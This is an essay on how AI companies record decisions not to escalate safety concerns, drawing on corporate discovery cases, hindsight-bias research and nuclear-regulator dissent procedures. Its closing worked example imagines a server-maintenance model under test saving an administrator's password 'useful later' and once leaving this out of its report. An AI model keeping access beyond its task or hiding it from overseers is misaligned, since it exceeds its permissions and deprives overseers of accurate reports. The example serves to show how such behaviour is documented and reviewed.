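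The training can't have caused the original mistake, because GM's staff had been treating the stalls as a customer convenience issue since well before 2008. ABA Journal's *Did 'corporate speak' and PowerPoint lead to complacency at GM?* links the convenience label to the company's guarded vocabulary. The label made the repair seem less urgent, and a habit of writing "condition" instead of "safety" could plausibly have made it harder to notice that the label was wrong. Valukas's evidence doesn't show how many deaths or days of delay the vocabulary caused.

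Guarded writing didn't protect GM either. Insurance Journal (2014) reported that GM's lawyers had failed to act on warnings of possible punitive damages. GM paid a $35 million civil penalty, then the legal maximum, for reporting the defect late. NHTSA (2014) publicly criticised the training, and GM had to disavow it. For a year, GM also had to give the regulator a monthly list of every safety issue its investigators were considering, so NHTSA learned of concerns that GM might later dismiss. Automotive Fleet's *GM Resolves NHTSA Oversight* (2017) reports that the switches had been linked to 124 deaths and 275 injuries by the time the settlement ended.

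### Google's disappearing chats

Three federal judges have closely examined how Google's employees guarded their writing, though the concern was competition law rather than safety. In September 2008 Kent Walker, then Google's top lawyer, asked employees to "think twice" before writing about "hot topics" and announced that staff chats would be off the record by default, which meant the messages disappeared after 24 hours. Because Google did not retain these chats, later training recommended them over email for sensitive subjects. In the court filings collected in Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in United States v. Google (Ad Tech)*, many employees ask colleagues to turn the chat history off, including one who explained, "I don't do History on".

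Google also taught staff to add a lawyer, a privilege label and a vague request for advice to sensitive business emails, according to a motion by the U.S. Department of Justice (2022). Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, admitted marking emails as privileged just to show that they were confidential (quoted in Edelman, *Google Discovery Violations in In re Google Digital Advertising Antitrust Litigation*).

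Judge Amit Mehta at first called Google's labelling of emails as privileged "eyebrow raising" but probably not punishable, according to ABA Journal's *Google's 'privileged' email labeling, said to prevent lawsuit disclosure, was 'eyebrow raising,'*. He later wrote that he was "taken aback" by how far Google went to keep its discussions off the record. Judge Leonie Brinkema called the Walker memo an "incredible smoking gun". In a third case, Judge James Donato found that Google had wilfully failed to preserve chats, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2024) recorded "even more troubling" evidence of improper privilege claims.

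The judges' penalties were milder than their language. Donato made Google pay some of the plaintiffs' legal fees and let the jury hold the missing chats against it. Mehta and Brinkema ruled against Google on other evidence and imposed no sanctions for the chats. In Brinkema's case, Google argued that the plaintiffs had not shown it had lost any relevant messages. After Donato's 2023 ruling, Google pointed out that it had produced over three million documents, including thousands of chats, according to the New York Post's *GOOGLE DELETE FUROR*.

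One figure from the filings comes close to measuring the effect. When Google stopped deleting chats automatically, the volume of substantive chats from two trial witnesses rose eightfold, according to the plaintiffs. The plaintiffs chose these two people, and the increase mainly shows how much Google had been deleting. Its employees had kept writing frankly, but in chats that would be deleted. An AI company could have the same problem if reviewers debate a case in disappearing messages and then enter "no action" in the official file.

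### Meta's safety researchers

The allegations against Meta are closer to AI companies' situation because they concern research into harm to users. In September 2025 The Washington Post reported that current and former employees had given Congress documents about the company's research on children in virtual reality. The employees alleged that Meta's lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes blocked such research after Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal studies in 2021. The documents reportedly included advice to researchers to involve lawyers so that privilege would apply, or to write more vaguely and avoid terms such as "illegal" and "not compliant".

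One researcher said a manager had ordered the deletion of an interview recording in which a teenager described adults propositioning his younger brother. Meta replied that privacy rules require companies to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. It called the wider account a false narrative assembled from a few examples. It also said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022.

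That number is a fair answer to the claim that Meta had stopped doing research, but it doesn't show what the researchers could write in those studies. In October 2025 a judge in Washington, DC, ruled that privilege did not protect certain communications in which Meta's lawyers had advised researchers about findings on harm to teenagers. The judge applied an exception for legal advice that furthers a crime or fraud. Meta disagreed, saying that the communications were routine legal advice and that nobody had destroyed any findings.

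### How large is the effect?

These cases show that some people wrote less, or wrote more vaguely, because of lawyers. They don't show how common this is, because they came to light through scandals and lawsuits at companies with an unusual amount to hide. A good study would compare safety teams whose notes a court could obtain with similar teams whose notes it couldn't, but no such study appears to exist.

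The best evidence from a neighbouring field concerns the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee. In 1993 many of its members learned that staff had been keeping transcripts of their meetings, and the Fed agreed to publish them after five years. Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, found that members then became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman's proposals. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, analysed the language of the same meetings and found that members conformed more but also prepared better. Judging by the paper's measure of influence, the better preparation mattered more.

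This is encouraging, but the committee members' discussion was transcribed, so they couldn't limit the record to "reviewed, no action". They also risked embarrassment rather than legal damages. Reviewers who can choose how much to write may respond to the same pressure by writing almost nothing.

There is better evidence that jurors punish companies for recording certain kinds of reasoning. Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?*, gave several hundred people eligible for jury service invented cases about dangerous products. Participants tended to award higher punitive damages against companies that had weighed the cost of a safety measure against the lives it would save. Something similar may have happened in a real Los Angeles case in 1999. Lawyers for six people burned in a Chevrolet Malibu relied on a 1973 memo in which a GM engineer estimated the cost of deaths in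 fuel fires at $2.40 per car. The jury awarded $4.9 billion, which the judge cut to about $1.2 billion.

### The case for writing it down

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that thorough safety records would reduce AI companies' liability, and that the companies are wrong to expect the opposite. US courts judge negligence by what was reasonable, not just by what was common. In a 1932 case, a court held tugboat owners responsible for lost cargo because their boats lacked working radios, which were cheap compared with the cargo, even though many other tugs lacked them too. Similarly, a court could treat a voluntary standard for AI, such as the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST, as evidence of what a careful developer does. A company with records can prove that it met the standard.

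Their evidence comes largely from other industries, including research in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that good documentation could reduce a nuclear operator's legal exposure. They don't compare the results of lawsuits against companies that kept good records with those against companies that kept poor ones. Their argument is also strongest for a company that made a reasonable decision. A record showing that the company knew what the standard required and ignored it will help the plaintiffs.

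Some real cases come from shareholder lawsuits in Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), shareholders sued the directors of AmSouth, a bank that had paid $50 million in penalties after failing to file suspicious activity reports. The directors won despite the bank's failures, largely because a consultant's report showed that they had set up a compliance system and received regular reports from it.

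Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had no such evidence. After listeria in its products killed three people in 2015, a shareholder obtained the board's minutes and found no sign that the directors regularly discussed food safety. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit against the directors go ahead in 2019, and the gap in the minutes was an important reason. Two years later a judge allowed a similar claim against Boeing's directors after crashes of its 737 Max had killed 346 people. The directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle.

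These cases concern directors' duties to shareholders, so they don't prove that a reviewer's note would help a company defend a lawsuit by an injured customer. They give a board good reason to want minutes of its safety discussions, but they give its lawyers less reason to want a candid note in every closed file, because a correctly closed file will rarely reach court, where the note could help the company.

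In 2001 the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about its mistakes and offering compensation when it was at fault. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) reports that new lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 a month for every 100,000 patient visits. Malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan for part of this time, so the programme may not explain the whole drop. But admitting mistakes didn't cause the surge in lawsuits that many hospital lawyers would have predicted.

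### Shelters in medicine and aviation

Other industries have tried to get candid records by keeping some of them out of court. The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets hospitals and doctors share analyses of medical errors with specialist organisations. With narrow exceptions, patients can't obtain these analyses for a lawsuit. They can still obtain the original medical records, even if the hospital has sent copies to these organisations.

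In 2017 the Florida Supreme Court ruled that a hospital couldn't use the Act to withhold incident reports that state law required it to keep. If Congress copied the Act for AI companies without changes, a note that another law required a company to write might not be protected.

Aviation's system began after a disaster that a shared warning might have prevented. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after the crew misunderstood an instruction about their approach. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided a crash after the same misunderstanding, and United had warned its own pilots but not TWA's.

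Since 1976 pilots and others have been able to report safety incidents to NASA, which removes their names before adding the reports to a public database. The aviation regulator generally won't fine a pilot for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, but this doesn't apply to accidents or crimes. The system works partly because NASA can't punish anyone and soon no longer knows who wrote the report. An AI company would find this anonymity hard to copy in records of its own decisions, since an auditor needs to know who closed a case.

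Airlines also run their own reporting programmes, and judges disagree about whether plaintiffs can see the reports. A federal court in Florida gave such reports limited protection in 1997, in a case about a crash in Colombia, but a court in Kentucky refused to protect them in 2008, after a crash in Lexington. A pilot deciding how frankly to write a report couldn't have known whether a court would protect it.

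Some companies have asked for broader protection through a "self-critical analysis" privilege, which would cover an organisation's honest criticism of itself. A judge in Washington, D.C. accepted a version of the idea in 1970 to protect hospital staff reviews, but many courts have rejected it since. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court refused to protect routine safety reviews carried out before an accident. The court thought companies would continue these reviews anyway to avoid accidents and the lawsuits that follow. A California appeals court rejected the privilege in 1996 because only the state's legislature can create one.

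The US Supreme Court was similarly sceptical in 1990, when a university tried to keep its tenure reviews secret. It accepted that some reviewers might become less candid, but thought others would support their judgments with specific examples to avoid accusations of bias. Most safety notes would also be better with specific examples. However, the Court was guessing how people would behave, as are the companies that predict people will stay silent.

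### What an AI shelter would cost

Neither the EU AI Act nor the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois appear to create a comparable privilege for internal safety notes. California's SB 53 exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments from public records requests, but an injured person can still demand the company's own documents in a lawsuit. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed in 2025, would have protected developers from some lawsuits over errors in AI tools used by professionals such as doctors, if the developers published technical information about their models. Kierans and colleagues propose capping the liability of developers that earn a safety certificate. Both proposals would make it less risky for a company to write candidly by reducing what it could lose, but its documents would still be open to discovery.

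Under a cap on damages, people harmed in a catastrophe might not receive full compensation. A privilege would let them sue for the full amount but take away some of the evidence they need to win. It would also hide a good deal from the public, which knows about GM's word list and Google's chat policy because a regulator and several courts obtained the documents.

A privilege for AI companies would keep more from victims than the Patient Safety Act does in medicine. When an operation goes wrong, the surgeon's actions are usually in the medical record, which the patient can get even if the hospital's analysis is privileged. When an AI company decides not to escalate a concern, its reasoning is a large part of what it did. If a privilege had covered OpenAI's discussions in June 2025, the Tumbler Ridge families could have read every message the shooter sent and still not learned who decided against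 calling the police.

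## How does knowing the outcome change the way an old decision is read?

When a reader knows that a closed case ended badly, the harm seems to have been more likely than it was, which is called hindsight bias. The decision also seems worse, even to a reader who knows exactly what the odds were, which is called outcome bias. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) puts the number of papers on hindsight bias at more than 800.

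Most of that research goes back to Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a 1975 paper that a medical journal reprinted in 2003. Students in Israel read short accounts of real events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read an ending, a different one for each group, so most of them believed something false. These are the average estimates for the war from one set of students:

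| Outcome | Students who read no ending | Students who read this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurka victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Across all the events, being told of an ending raised the estimate of its likelihood in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average. It also changed which facts seemed important. Students who thought the British had won gave more weight to a line about British officers learning caution after some defeats. Someone who reads an old safety case knowing how it ended could likewise give more weight to one alarming message in a long conversation.

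Fischhoff then asked other students to answer as if they did not know the ending. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. When students guessed what people who had not been told the ending had answered, their guesses were 8.7 points too high. A judge or auditor who tries to ignore the outcome may therefore have little success.

The effect is smaller and less reliable than it looks from those numbers. A meta-analysis of 95 studies by Guilbault and colleagues (2004) found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations, which means that about 65% of people who know the outcome give a higher estimate than the average person who doesn't. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen et al., 2021) repeated the second of Fischhoff's experiments with 890 people and found an effect of 0.60. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda et al., 2025) repeated it with 431 Brazilians and found no significant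 difference, with a pooled effect of only 0.12. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's register of replications, lists one success and two failures, but the failures have such similar titles and conclusions that they may well report the same data.

### Good decisions with bad endings

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested whether people would rate a decision lower after a bad result, even when the result gave them no new information about the odds. They gave 20 students a set of medical cases. In one, a man with chest pain has a bypass operation that should add five years to his life but kills 8% of patients. The students rated the decision to operate from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), once in a version where the man lived and once in a version where he died. Across all the cases, they rated decisions 0.70 points higher when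 the outcome was good. Seven of the eight students who were asked whether outcomes should count said no, but those seven showed the same bias.

The sample was only twenty students, but the result has held up better than Fischhoff's. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, tested 692 people, each of whom read only one version of the bypass case. The effect was 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, and still 0.64 among people who said outcomes should not count.

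A reader could suspect that the doctor knew something the case left out. To address this, Baron and Hershey used gambles on a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man turns down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated this choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The students knew the exact odds in both cases, so stating a probability in a note will not by itself stop a reader from blaming the writer for bad luck.

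### The flood

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how knowing the outcome could affect judgments in court. They played 76 Stanford students a recorded hearing about a city with a new drawbridge. Debris caught under it might cause a flood in winter, when nobody was on duty to raise the bridge. An operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do $1 million of damage, so the operator was worth hiring only if the annual chance of a flood exceeded 10%.

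Some students played city planners deciding whether to hire the operator. Others played jurors in a trial held after the city had decided not to and a flood had damaged a bakery. Both groups saw practically the same evidence, but 24% of the planners wanted to hire the operator, while 57% of the jurors found the city at fault for not having one.

The jurors were instructed to use only the information available when the city made its decision. Some jurors also heard the judge warn them about hindsight and ask them to think of ways events might have turned out differently. This group found the city liable about as often as the other jurors did (56.0% compared with 57.7%).

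A modest bias can change the verdict when a case is near a legal threshold. In Fischhoff's first experiment, telling people how events ended roughly doubled the odds they gave that outcome. If a juror would have put the chance of a flood at 7% beforehand, doubling the odds raises it to about 13%. The juror would then find the city negligent instead of reasonable if the threshold for negligence lies between those two figures.

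The experiment can't show which group was right, though. Kamin and Rachlinski point out that the planners may have been too relaxed about something that had never happened. The participants were also students deciding alone, without a jury's discussion or instructions on the burden of proof.

According to Kamin and Rachlinski, earlier researchers had tried to reduce hindsight bias by warning people about it, urging them to try harder and paying them for unbiased answers, all without success. Asking people to consider other outcomes had reduced the bias in some studies, but participants in those studies had to write down reasons why something else might have happened. The judge in the flood trial only asked jurors to think about other outcomes. An auditor could easily write down such reasons before judging a file. This seems worth doing, although no known technique removes the bias completely.

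A court could hide the outcome by having one jury decide whether the defendant was careless before anybody mentions the damage. This is hard to do, because jurors can guess from the fact that there is a trial that damage occurred. Hiding the outcome is easier for a company in most of its closed cases, since it can give reviewers the file as it stood on the day of the decision. This won't work for the Tumbler Ridge decision, because any reviewer would recognise the case.

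### One disaster in a thousand cases

Suppose a team closes 1,000 cases in a year and judges that each carries a 0.2% chance of serious harm. If its estimates are correct and the cases are independent, it should expect two serious harms. The chance of none is 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 14%. That leaves about an 86% chance that the team will have to explain at least one serious harm, even though its estimates were correct.

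One disaster therefore doesn't show that the estimate was wrong. Having only one is evidence against a much higher figure. If the true risk had been 1% per case, the team should have expected ten harms, and the chance of seeing no more than one would have been about 1 in 2,000. If the 0.2% estimate were right, five or more harms would happen only about 5% of the time, so a year that bad would be a reason to doubt the estimate but wouldn't disprove it.

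Nobody can do this calculation if the notes say only "low risk". After a disaster, the team's critics can take "low" to mean 1 in 20 and its lawyers can take it to mean 1 in 5,000. Asking the reviewers what they meant doesn't solve the problem. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth had people estimate the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Mao. Weeks or months later, when people believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they had. An honest reviewer could likewise testify to having been more worried than they were, which would help the team's critics.

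The numbers have to cover the whole batch, including the 998 or so cases that came to nothing. Otherwise, a reader sees one estimate of 0.2% next to one disaster. Even a complete set is a weak test of the team's estimates. If the true risk were 0.5% per case, two and a half times the team's estimate, there would still be a 44% chance of fewer than five harms. Harms that nobody traces back to a closed case would make the team look better than it is. If one mistaken assumption affected hundreds of the cases, they would not be independent, and several harms could come from that single error.

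An accurate estimate also doesn't prove that closing the cases was right. If the possible harm was several deaths and escalation would have taken an hour, a 0.2% risk might have been worth escalating.

### When the outcome is fair evidence

People who made a decision have an interest in dismissing criticism of it as hindsight. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after allegations of a €3.2 billion fraud, and European regulators then found deficiencies in how Germany's accounting watchdog had handled early warnings. The watchdog replied that the regulators' findings were "distorted by hindsight bias", as Bigus and Georgiou recount in *How to Design Auditor Liability When Judges Suffer from Hindsight Bias*. But the Financial Times had questioned Wirecard's accounts in 2015, so critics could point to warnings that were public at the time.

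A reader can also use an outcome to infer something about the decision that isn't in the file. Baron and Hershey accept this, and Pelled, in *Tort Liability, Court Errors and Rational Hindsight Bias*, analyses courts that don't know how careful a defendant was and treat the accident as evidence of it. Suppose an auditor believes that a company closes one case in ten carelessly, and that careless closures lead to harm 2% of the time and careful ones 0.2%. Out of 10,000 closed cases, the 1,000 careless ones produce 20 harms and the 9,000 careful ones produce 18. An auditor who knows only that a case ended in harm can therefore, without any bias, raise the probability that it was closed carelessly from 10% to 53%.

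Now suppose the file contains a detailed note showing what the reviewer checked, and the auditor thinks only one in 100 files with notes like that comes from a careless closure. The same calculation gives two harms from careless closures and about 20 from careful ones. The harm should therefore raise the auditor's suspicion of carelessness only from 1% to about 9%, and a jump to 50% would be too large.

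The more fully a file records what the reviewer knew and did, the less the outcome should affect how readers judge the decision. If the record were complete, the outcome would add nothing about the quality of that decision, although it could still be evidence that similar cases are riskier than the company had thought. A company can estimate how much knowing the outcome biases readers by giving the same complete file to two groups and telling only one of them how the case ended. If the readers who know the ending condemn the decision much more often, most of the difference is probably bias.

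Written probabilities may help here too. Bigus and Georgiou cite a 1998 experiment by Kelman and colleagues in which people who could calculate the odds of an event did not revise them after learning what had happened. But the roulette students also knew the odds and still blamed the loser, so knowing the odds seems better at keeping people from revising an estimate than at keeping them from blaming the person who made it.

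### Does a record protect its author?

The city in the flood experiment had a memo from its own disaster commission, which listed flooding among the dangers of the new bridge and recommended that the city consider a winter operator. Even after seeing the memo, three-quarters of the planners didn't think the operator was worth the money. After a flood, the same memo looks like a warning that the city ignored. Everyone in the experiment saw it, so the results don't show how much it contributed to the verdicts.

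Researchers have tested this more directly with mock trials of financial auditors. In *The Impact of Audit Evidence Documentation on Jurors’ Negligence Verdicts* (Backof, 2015), jurors were more likely to find auditors negligent if the auditors' working papers showed that they had considered alternative accounting treatments. The papers made the error seem more foreseeable. Backof qualifies this finding for working papers that combined these notes with other documentation, so the rest of the file seems to matter too.

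According to a follow-up study, *The Relative Effects of Identifying Versus Investigating Fraud Risks*, Reffett found something similar for fraud in 2010. People were more likely to hold auditors liable for missing a fraud if the auditors had identified it as a risk and investigated it than if they had done neither. This is a bad incentive because it penalizes auditors for being more careful.

Warnings that auditors publish, rather than leave in their files, have had mixed effects on how auditors are later judged. *Evidence on how different interventions affect juror assessment of auditor legal culpability* (Brown, Majors and Peecher, 2020) found in experiments that jurors blamed an audit firm less for missing a fraud if its published report had flagged the disputed area as a critical matter. But a dissertation, *Effects of the concept release on the auditor's reporting model*, found that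 an emphasis paragraph in the published report led to more guilty verdicts, even when the paragraph concerned a different account from the one that went wrong.

These experiments support the fear that a candid note can hurt its author. However, they are about auditors, and nobody seems to have run a similar experiment on notes about AI safety. They also compare only auditors who have already missed something, so they can't be used to measure how often writing down the reasons changes a decision and prevents a lawsuit.

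### Where the law limits hindsight

Negligence law forbids hindsight in principle. A court is supposed to ask what a reasonable person would have done with what the defendant knew or should have known at the time. American judges often explain this with a formula from 1947, under which a defendant is negligent if they failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. But jurors usually have to estimate that probability after the event. Judges seem less prone to hindsight bias than jurors, according to the research that Bigus and Georgiou review, but they still show it.

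The business judgment rule gives company directors much stronger protection. Courts in Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, presume that directors were informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed their decision was best for the company. Unless shareholders rebut that presumption, the court won't ask whether the decision was wise. In 2009 a Delaware judge used this reasoning to dismiss claims that Citigroup's directors should have seen the subprime mortgage crisis coming.

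The business judgment rule doesn't protect directors who never informed themselves. In 1985 the directors of Trans Union lost its protection because they approved the sale of the company after a two-hour meeting, without seeing a study of what it was worth. A record of the process can help directors against shareholders, as in the AmSouth case, but the rule gives a company no defence against someone whom its product or customer has injured.

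A federal rule of evidence deals with another kind of hindsight. If a company improves its precautions after an accident, plaintiffs generally can't use the improvement to prove that it had been negligent. Without this rule, a company might put off an obvious repair for fear of seeming to admit fault. The rule doesn't cover changes made before the injury, so the exact date OpenAI loosened its test for calling the police could matter in the Tumbler Ridge cases.

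In some lawsuits, the law allows juries to use hindsight. Under a 1978 California Supreme Court decision, a jury can find a product's design defective if, in hindsight, the design carried too much preventable danger. A careful note about what the designers knew at the time is a much weaker defence to such a claim. Courts are still deciding when a chatbot counts as a product.

In 2012 an Italian criminal court sentenced six scientists and a former official to six years in prison. They had met to assess earthquake risk in L'Aquila six days before an earthquake there killed about 300 people. *Looking Backward and Forward* (Bernstein et al., 2016) treats the verdict as an example of hindsight bias. An appeals court acquitted the scientists in 2014 and cut the official's sentence to two years. The prosecutors had always said that the case was about misleading reassurance, not a failure to predict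 an earthquake, so hindsight may be only part of the explanation.

Lawmakers could extend something like the business judgment rule to safety decisions. Brown and colleagues tested a version for financial auditors that told jurors not to second-guess judgments made in good faith and with a reasonable basis. Jurors who heard the rule blamed the audit firm less on average, but the minority who still found against the firm awarded higher damages than jurors who had not heard the rule.

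Bigus and Georgiou warn that milder reforms can fail too. In their mathematical model, a biased judge credits an auditor with less work than the auditor did. Suppose, in a simplified version, that an accident costs 100, that its probability is 1/(1 + effort), and that each unit of effort costs 1. The total expected cost to society is lowest at 9 units of effort, where the chance of an accident is 10% and the total is 19. If the judge undercounts effort by 4 units, the auditor will do 13 units to avoid liability, since that costs less than 19. If the judge undercounts by 12, satisfying the court would take 21 units, which costs more than 19, so the auditor does 9 and pays for any accident.

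Slight hindsight bias in the courts therefore produces too much caution in this model, and training judges to be slightly less biased can increase the waste. Capping damages generally doesn't solve the problem either. For a company deciding whether to report its users, too much caution would mean sending the police to the homes of more people who were never going to hurt anyone.

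## What should the record contain, and who should see it?

A full record of a decision not to escalate should have nine fields. Most have a precedent in law or in an organisation's practice. The estimated chance that the decision is wrong has no precedent, and a statement of the decision-maker's interest has only a partial one, so the case for including those two rests on argument instead of experience.

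The nearest precedent for the review date is METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the EU code of practice. A developer that adopted it would normally reassess its most capable model at least every six months. METR doesn't recommend the template as ideal.

| Field | Purpose | Nearest existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| What was observed | To keep the facts separate from the interpretation | The GDPR requires the facts of every data breach. |
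| Threshold, fixed in advance | To stop anyone moving the bar after seeing the result | US nuclear plants apply eight fixed criteria. |
| Evidence for and against | To make the writer look for signs of danger | US health privacy rules list four factors to consider. |
| Explanations considered | To let a reader see why the writer rejected the alternatives | No rule, but Anthropic tested rival explanations for its 2026 incidents. |
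| Estimated chance of being wrong | To let somebody check a whole batch of decisions | None |
| Dissent and the answer to it | To keep an objection from disappearing | The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has a formal programme. |
| Who decided, and their interest | To identify who had authority and what they stood to gain | US device makers had to name whoever decided not to investigate a complaint, until February 2026. |
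| What would reopen the case | To commit the company before the next result arrives | The EU code asks when the case for accepting a risk would no longer hold. |
| Review date | To make someone look again even if nothing happens | METR's template |

### The fields that are hardest to fill in

The threshold entry should quote the rule in force at the time of the decision, because people may later argue about its wording, as they have over OpenAI's rule for calling the police. Often no threshold covers an anomaly. The team can then write one, such as "we will escalate if the model does this again after we tell it not to", before running follow-up tests. A team that chooses the threshold after seeing the results can usually find one that doesn't require escalation.

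A writer who estimates the chance that the decision not to escalate was wrong has to define "wrong". One workable definition is that a more senior group, given everything known by the review date, would say the team should have escalated. The company can then check the estimates without waiting for a disaster. If a team puts the chance at 5% in each of 200 cases, the senior group should overturn about ten when it reviews them all. If it overturns 30, the team is overconfident. Each estimate can be a rough range, such as "between 1% and 5%".

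A statement of interest should cover anything particular to the case, such as whether the decision-maker built the safeguard in question or whether a launch date depends on the decision. Disclosing only that they own shares in the company is useless, since most of their colleagues probably do too.

The conditions for reopening a case should be events that somebody will notice. METR's template lists several that would trigger a quick retest, including giving the model new tools, letting new teams use it and doubling the effective computing power behind it. In a September 2026 letter, two senior members of Congress, Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, asked the NRC what would make it restore any of the nuclear safety requirements it was removing (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). They also asked for every formal staff dissent about the changes and the managers' replies, which they could do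 only because the NRC has a system for recording dissent.

### How the NRC records dissent

The NRC has had a procedure for "differing professional opinions" since 1980. It is for employees who disagree with a position the agency has already adopted, and a separate process covers drafts. The rules that the NRC (2023) adopted, since revised, work as follows:

1. The employee files a statement setting out the official position, the objection, an alternative and what could happen if the agency doesn't change course. The employee also rates the issue's urgency, complexity and importance to safety as high, medium or low.
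2. A panel, normally of three people, reviews the objection. One member comes from the employee's own list of suggestions, if there is one. As far as possible, nobody on the panel helped to form the disputed position.
3. The panel summarises the objection and asks the employee to agree to the summary before it starts work. It may not consider the employee's motives or qualifications.
4. A senior manager, who doesn't have to follow the panel's advice, makes the decision. The manager must explain it in enough detail for "an independent reader" to understand the reasons.
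5. The NRC keeps the file for 30 years. The employee can ask managers to consider publishing it.

The NRC aimed to finish all this in 135 business days, or more than six months, and an employee who lost could then appeal.

Reviews found that the programme worked less well than the rules suggest. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2000) drew on interviews with 27 people who had experience of the programme. Only nine thought the agency had directly addressed their issue, although 18 said they would use the programme again. One case had been open for about nine years. In another, according to the employee who filed it, a panel member had to check his own calculations. The files were incomplete, and the agency had no accurate list of its cases.

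Many employees also thought that dissent would damage their careers. In a 2015 survey, only 68% of NRC staff said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation (Lochbaum, 2018, *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*). Utility Dive reported that in a leaked internal study, employees said managers had passed them over for promotion after they used the agency's dissent programmes. Surveys cited in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* found that only 15% of staff would raise a safety concern through the dissent programme. Lochbaum worked for the group, which is a longstanding critic of the NRC, but the agency's own auditors had found the same fear in 2000.

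Harrison's (2018) internal review, *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, collected more than 400 concerns about the NRC's two formal dissent processes. People who had filed dissents mostly doubted that the processes worked, while the managers who decided the cases mostly complained about the time they took. Harrison recommended putting less effort into minor or repeated objections, without making objections harder to file.

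In a 2025 assessment, the NRC reported that staff had filed 63 differing professional opinions since 2008 and appealed 25 of the decisions, and that only one appeal had changed the outcome. It abolished appeals and decided to document and close objections of low significance without further action. Its March 2026 revision cut the target time from 135 business days to between 11 and 21, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026).

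One successful appeal in 25 is weak evidence that appeals were a waste of time. The first decisions may have been right, or senior managers may have been reluctant to overrule their colleagues. The figure also does not show how many of the 63 dissents changed something at the first stage.

An AI company preparing a launch can't wait six months for a panel, but it could copy two of the NRC's rules with little extra work. The dissenter should approve the wording of the objection, and the answer should make sense to a reader who wasn't involved. The company should also record how serious the dissenter thinks the issue is. If only managers rate its seriousness, they can dismiss an objection by calling it minor.

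### A line or a page

Reviewers could not fill in nine fields for every automated flag, so AI companies could follow FinCEN's advice to banks and save longer explanations for complex cases. For most flags, a reviewer would write one line giving a reason that someone else could check, such as "The threat is dialogue from a screenplay the user uploaded in the same chat." Software would add the date, the case number and the reviewer's name.

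A case would need a full record if any of these were true:

- A test result was inconclusive, or fell within a margin of the threshold that the company had set beforehand.
- Somebody who examined the case recommended escalating it.
- The company took the case seriously enough to act on it, for example by banning the user.
- Nobody could explain the behaviour, and it could have done serious harm outside a test.

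OpenAI's June 2025 decision about the Tumbler Ridge shooter would have qualified under both the second and third conditions.

The cost depends mainly on how many cases need the full version. Suppose that people at a company close 100,000 flags a year, that a one-line reason takes a minute, and that a full record takes five hours, including a second person's check. With 2,000 working hours in a year, the cost would be:

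| Share of cases with a full record | Hours a year | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,667 | 0.8 |
| 0.1% | 2,165 | 1.1 |
| 1% | 6,650 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 51,500 | 26 |
| All | 500,000 | 250 |

A large AI company can easily handle the 1% version. At 10%, managers would probably look for ways to avoid the work, and the records would get worse.

The person who decides whether a case needs a full record is often the one who would have to write it. Software should therefore check the conditions for a full record where it can, such as whether the company banned the user, and auditors should include cases with only a one-line record in their samples. When software closes a flag that no person has seen, it should log its version and the score it gave the flag, so that auditors can sample those cases too.

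### A good record and a poor one

Suppose a company is testing a model that will maintain its servers. In a few runs, the model finds an administrator's password and saves it in a file of notes that it can read in later sessions. The password is a dummy, and the task didn't require it. The team decides not to escalate and writes this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What was observed | On 12 May the model saved the password in 4 of 600 runs, with the comment "useful later". In one of the four, its final report did not mention this. Transcripts attached. |
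| Threshold | Rule of 3 March: escalate if a model keeps access for any purpose beyond its task, or conceals that it has done so. |
| Evidence for and against | For: the task did not need the password, and one report left it out. Against: the prompt told the model to save anything it might need. We deleted that line and saw no saved passwords in 1,800 new runs. If the line made no difference, all four cases would fall in the first 600 runs less than 1% of the time. |
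| Explanations considered | An overly broad instruction: likely. A mistake about what it may save: possible. Keeping access for an aim of its own: unlikely. It never used the password in 200 later sessions, but that cannot rule out a rate below about 1.5%. |
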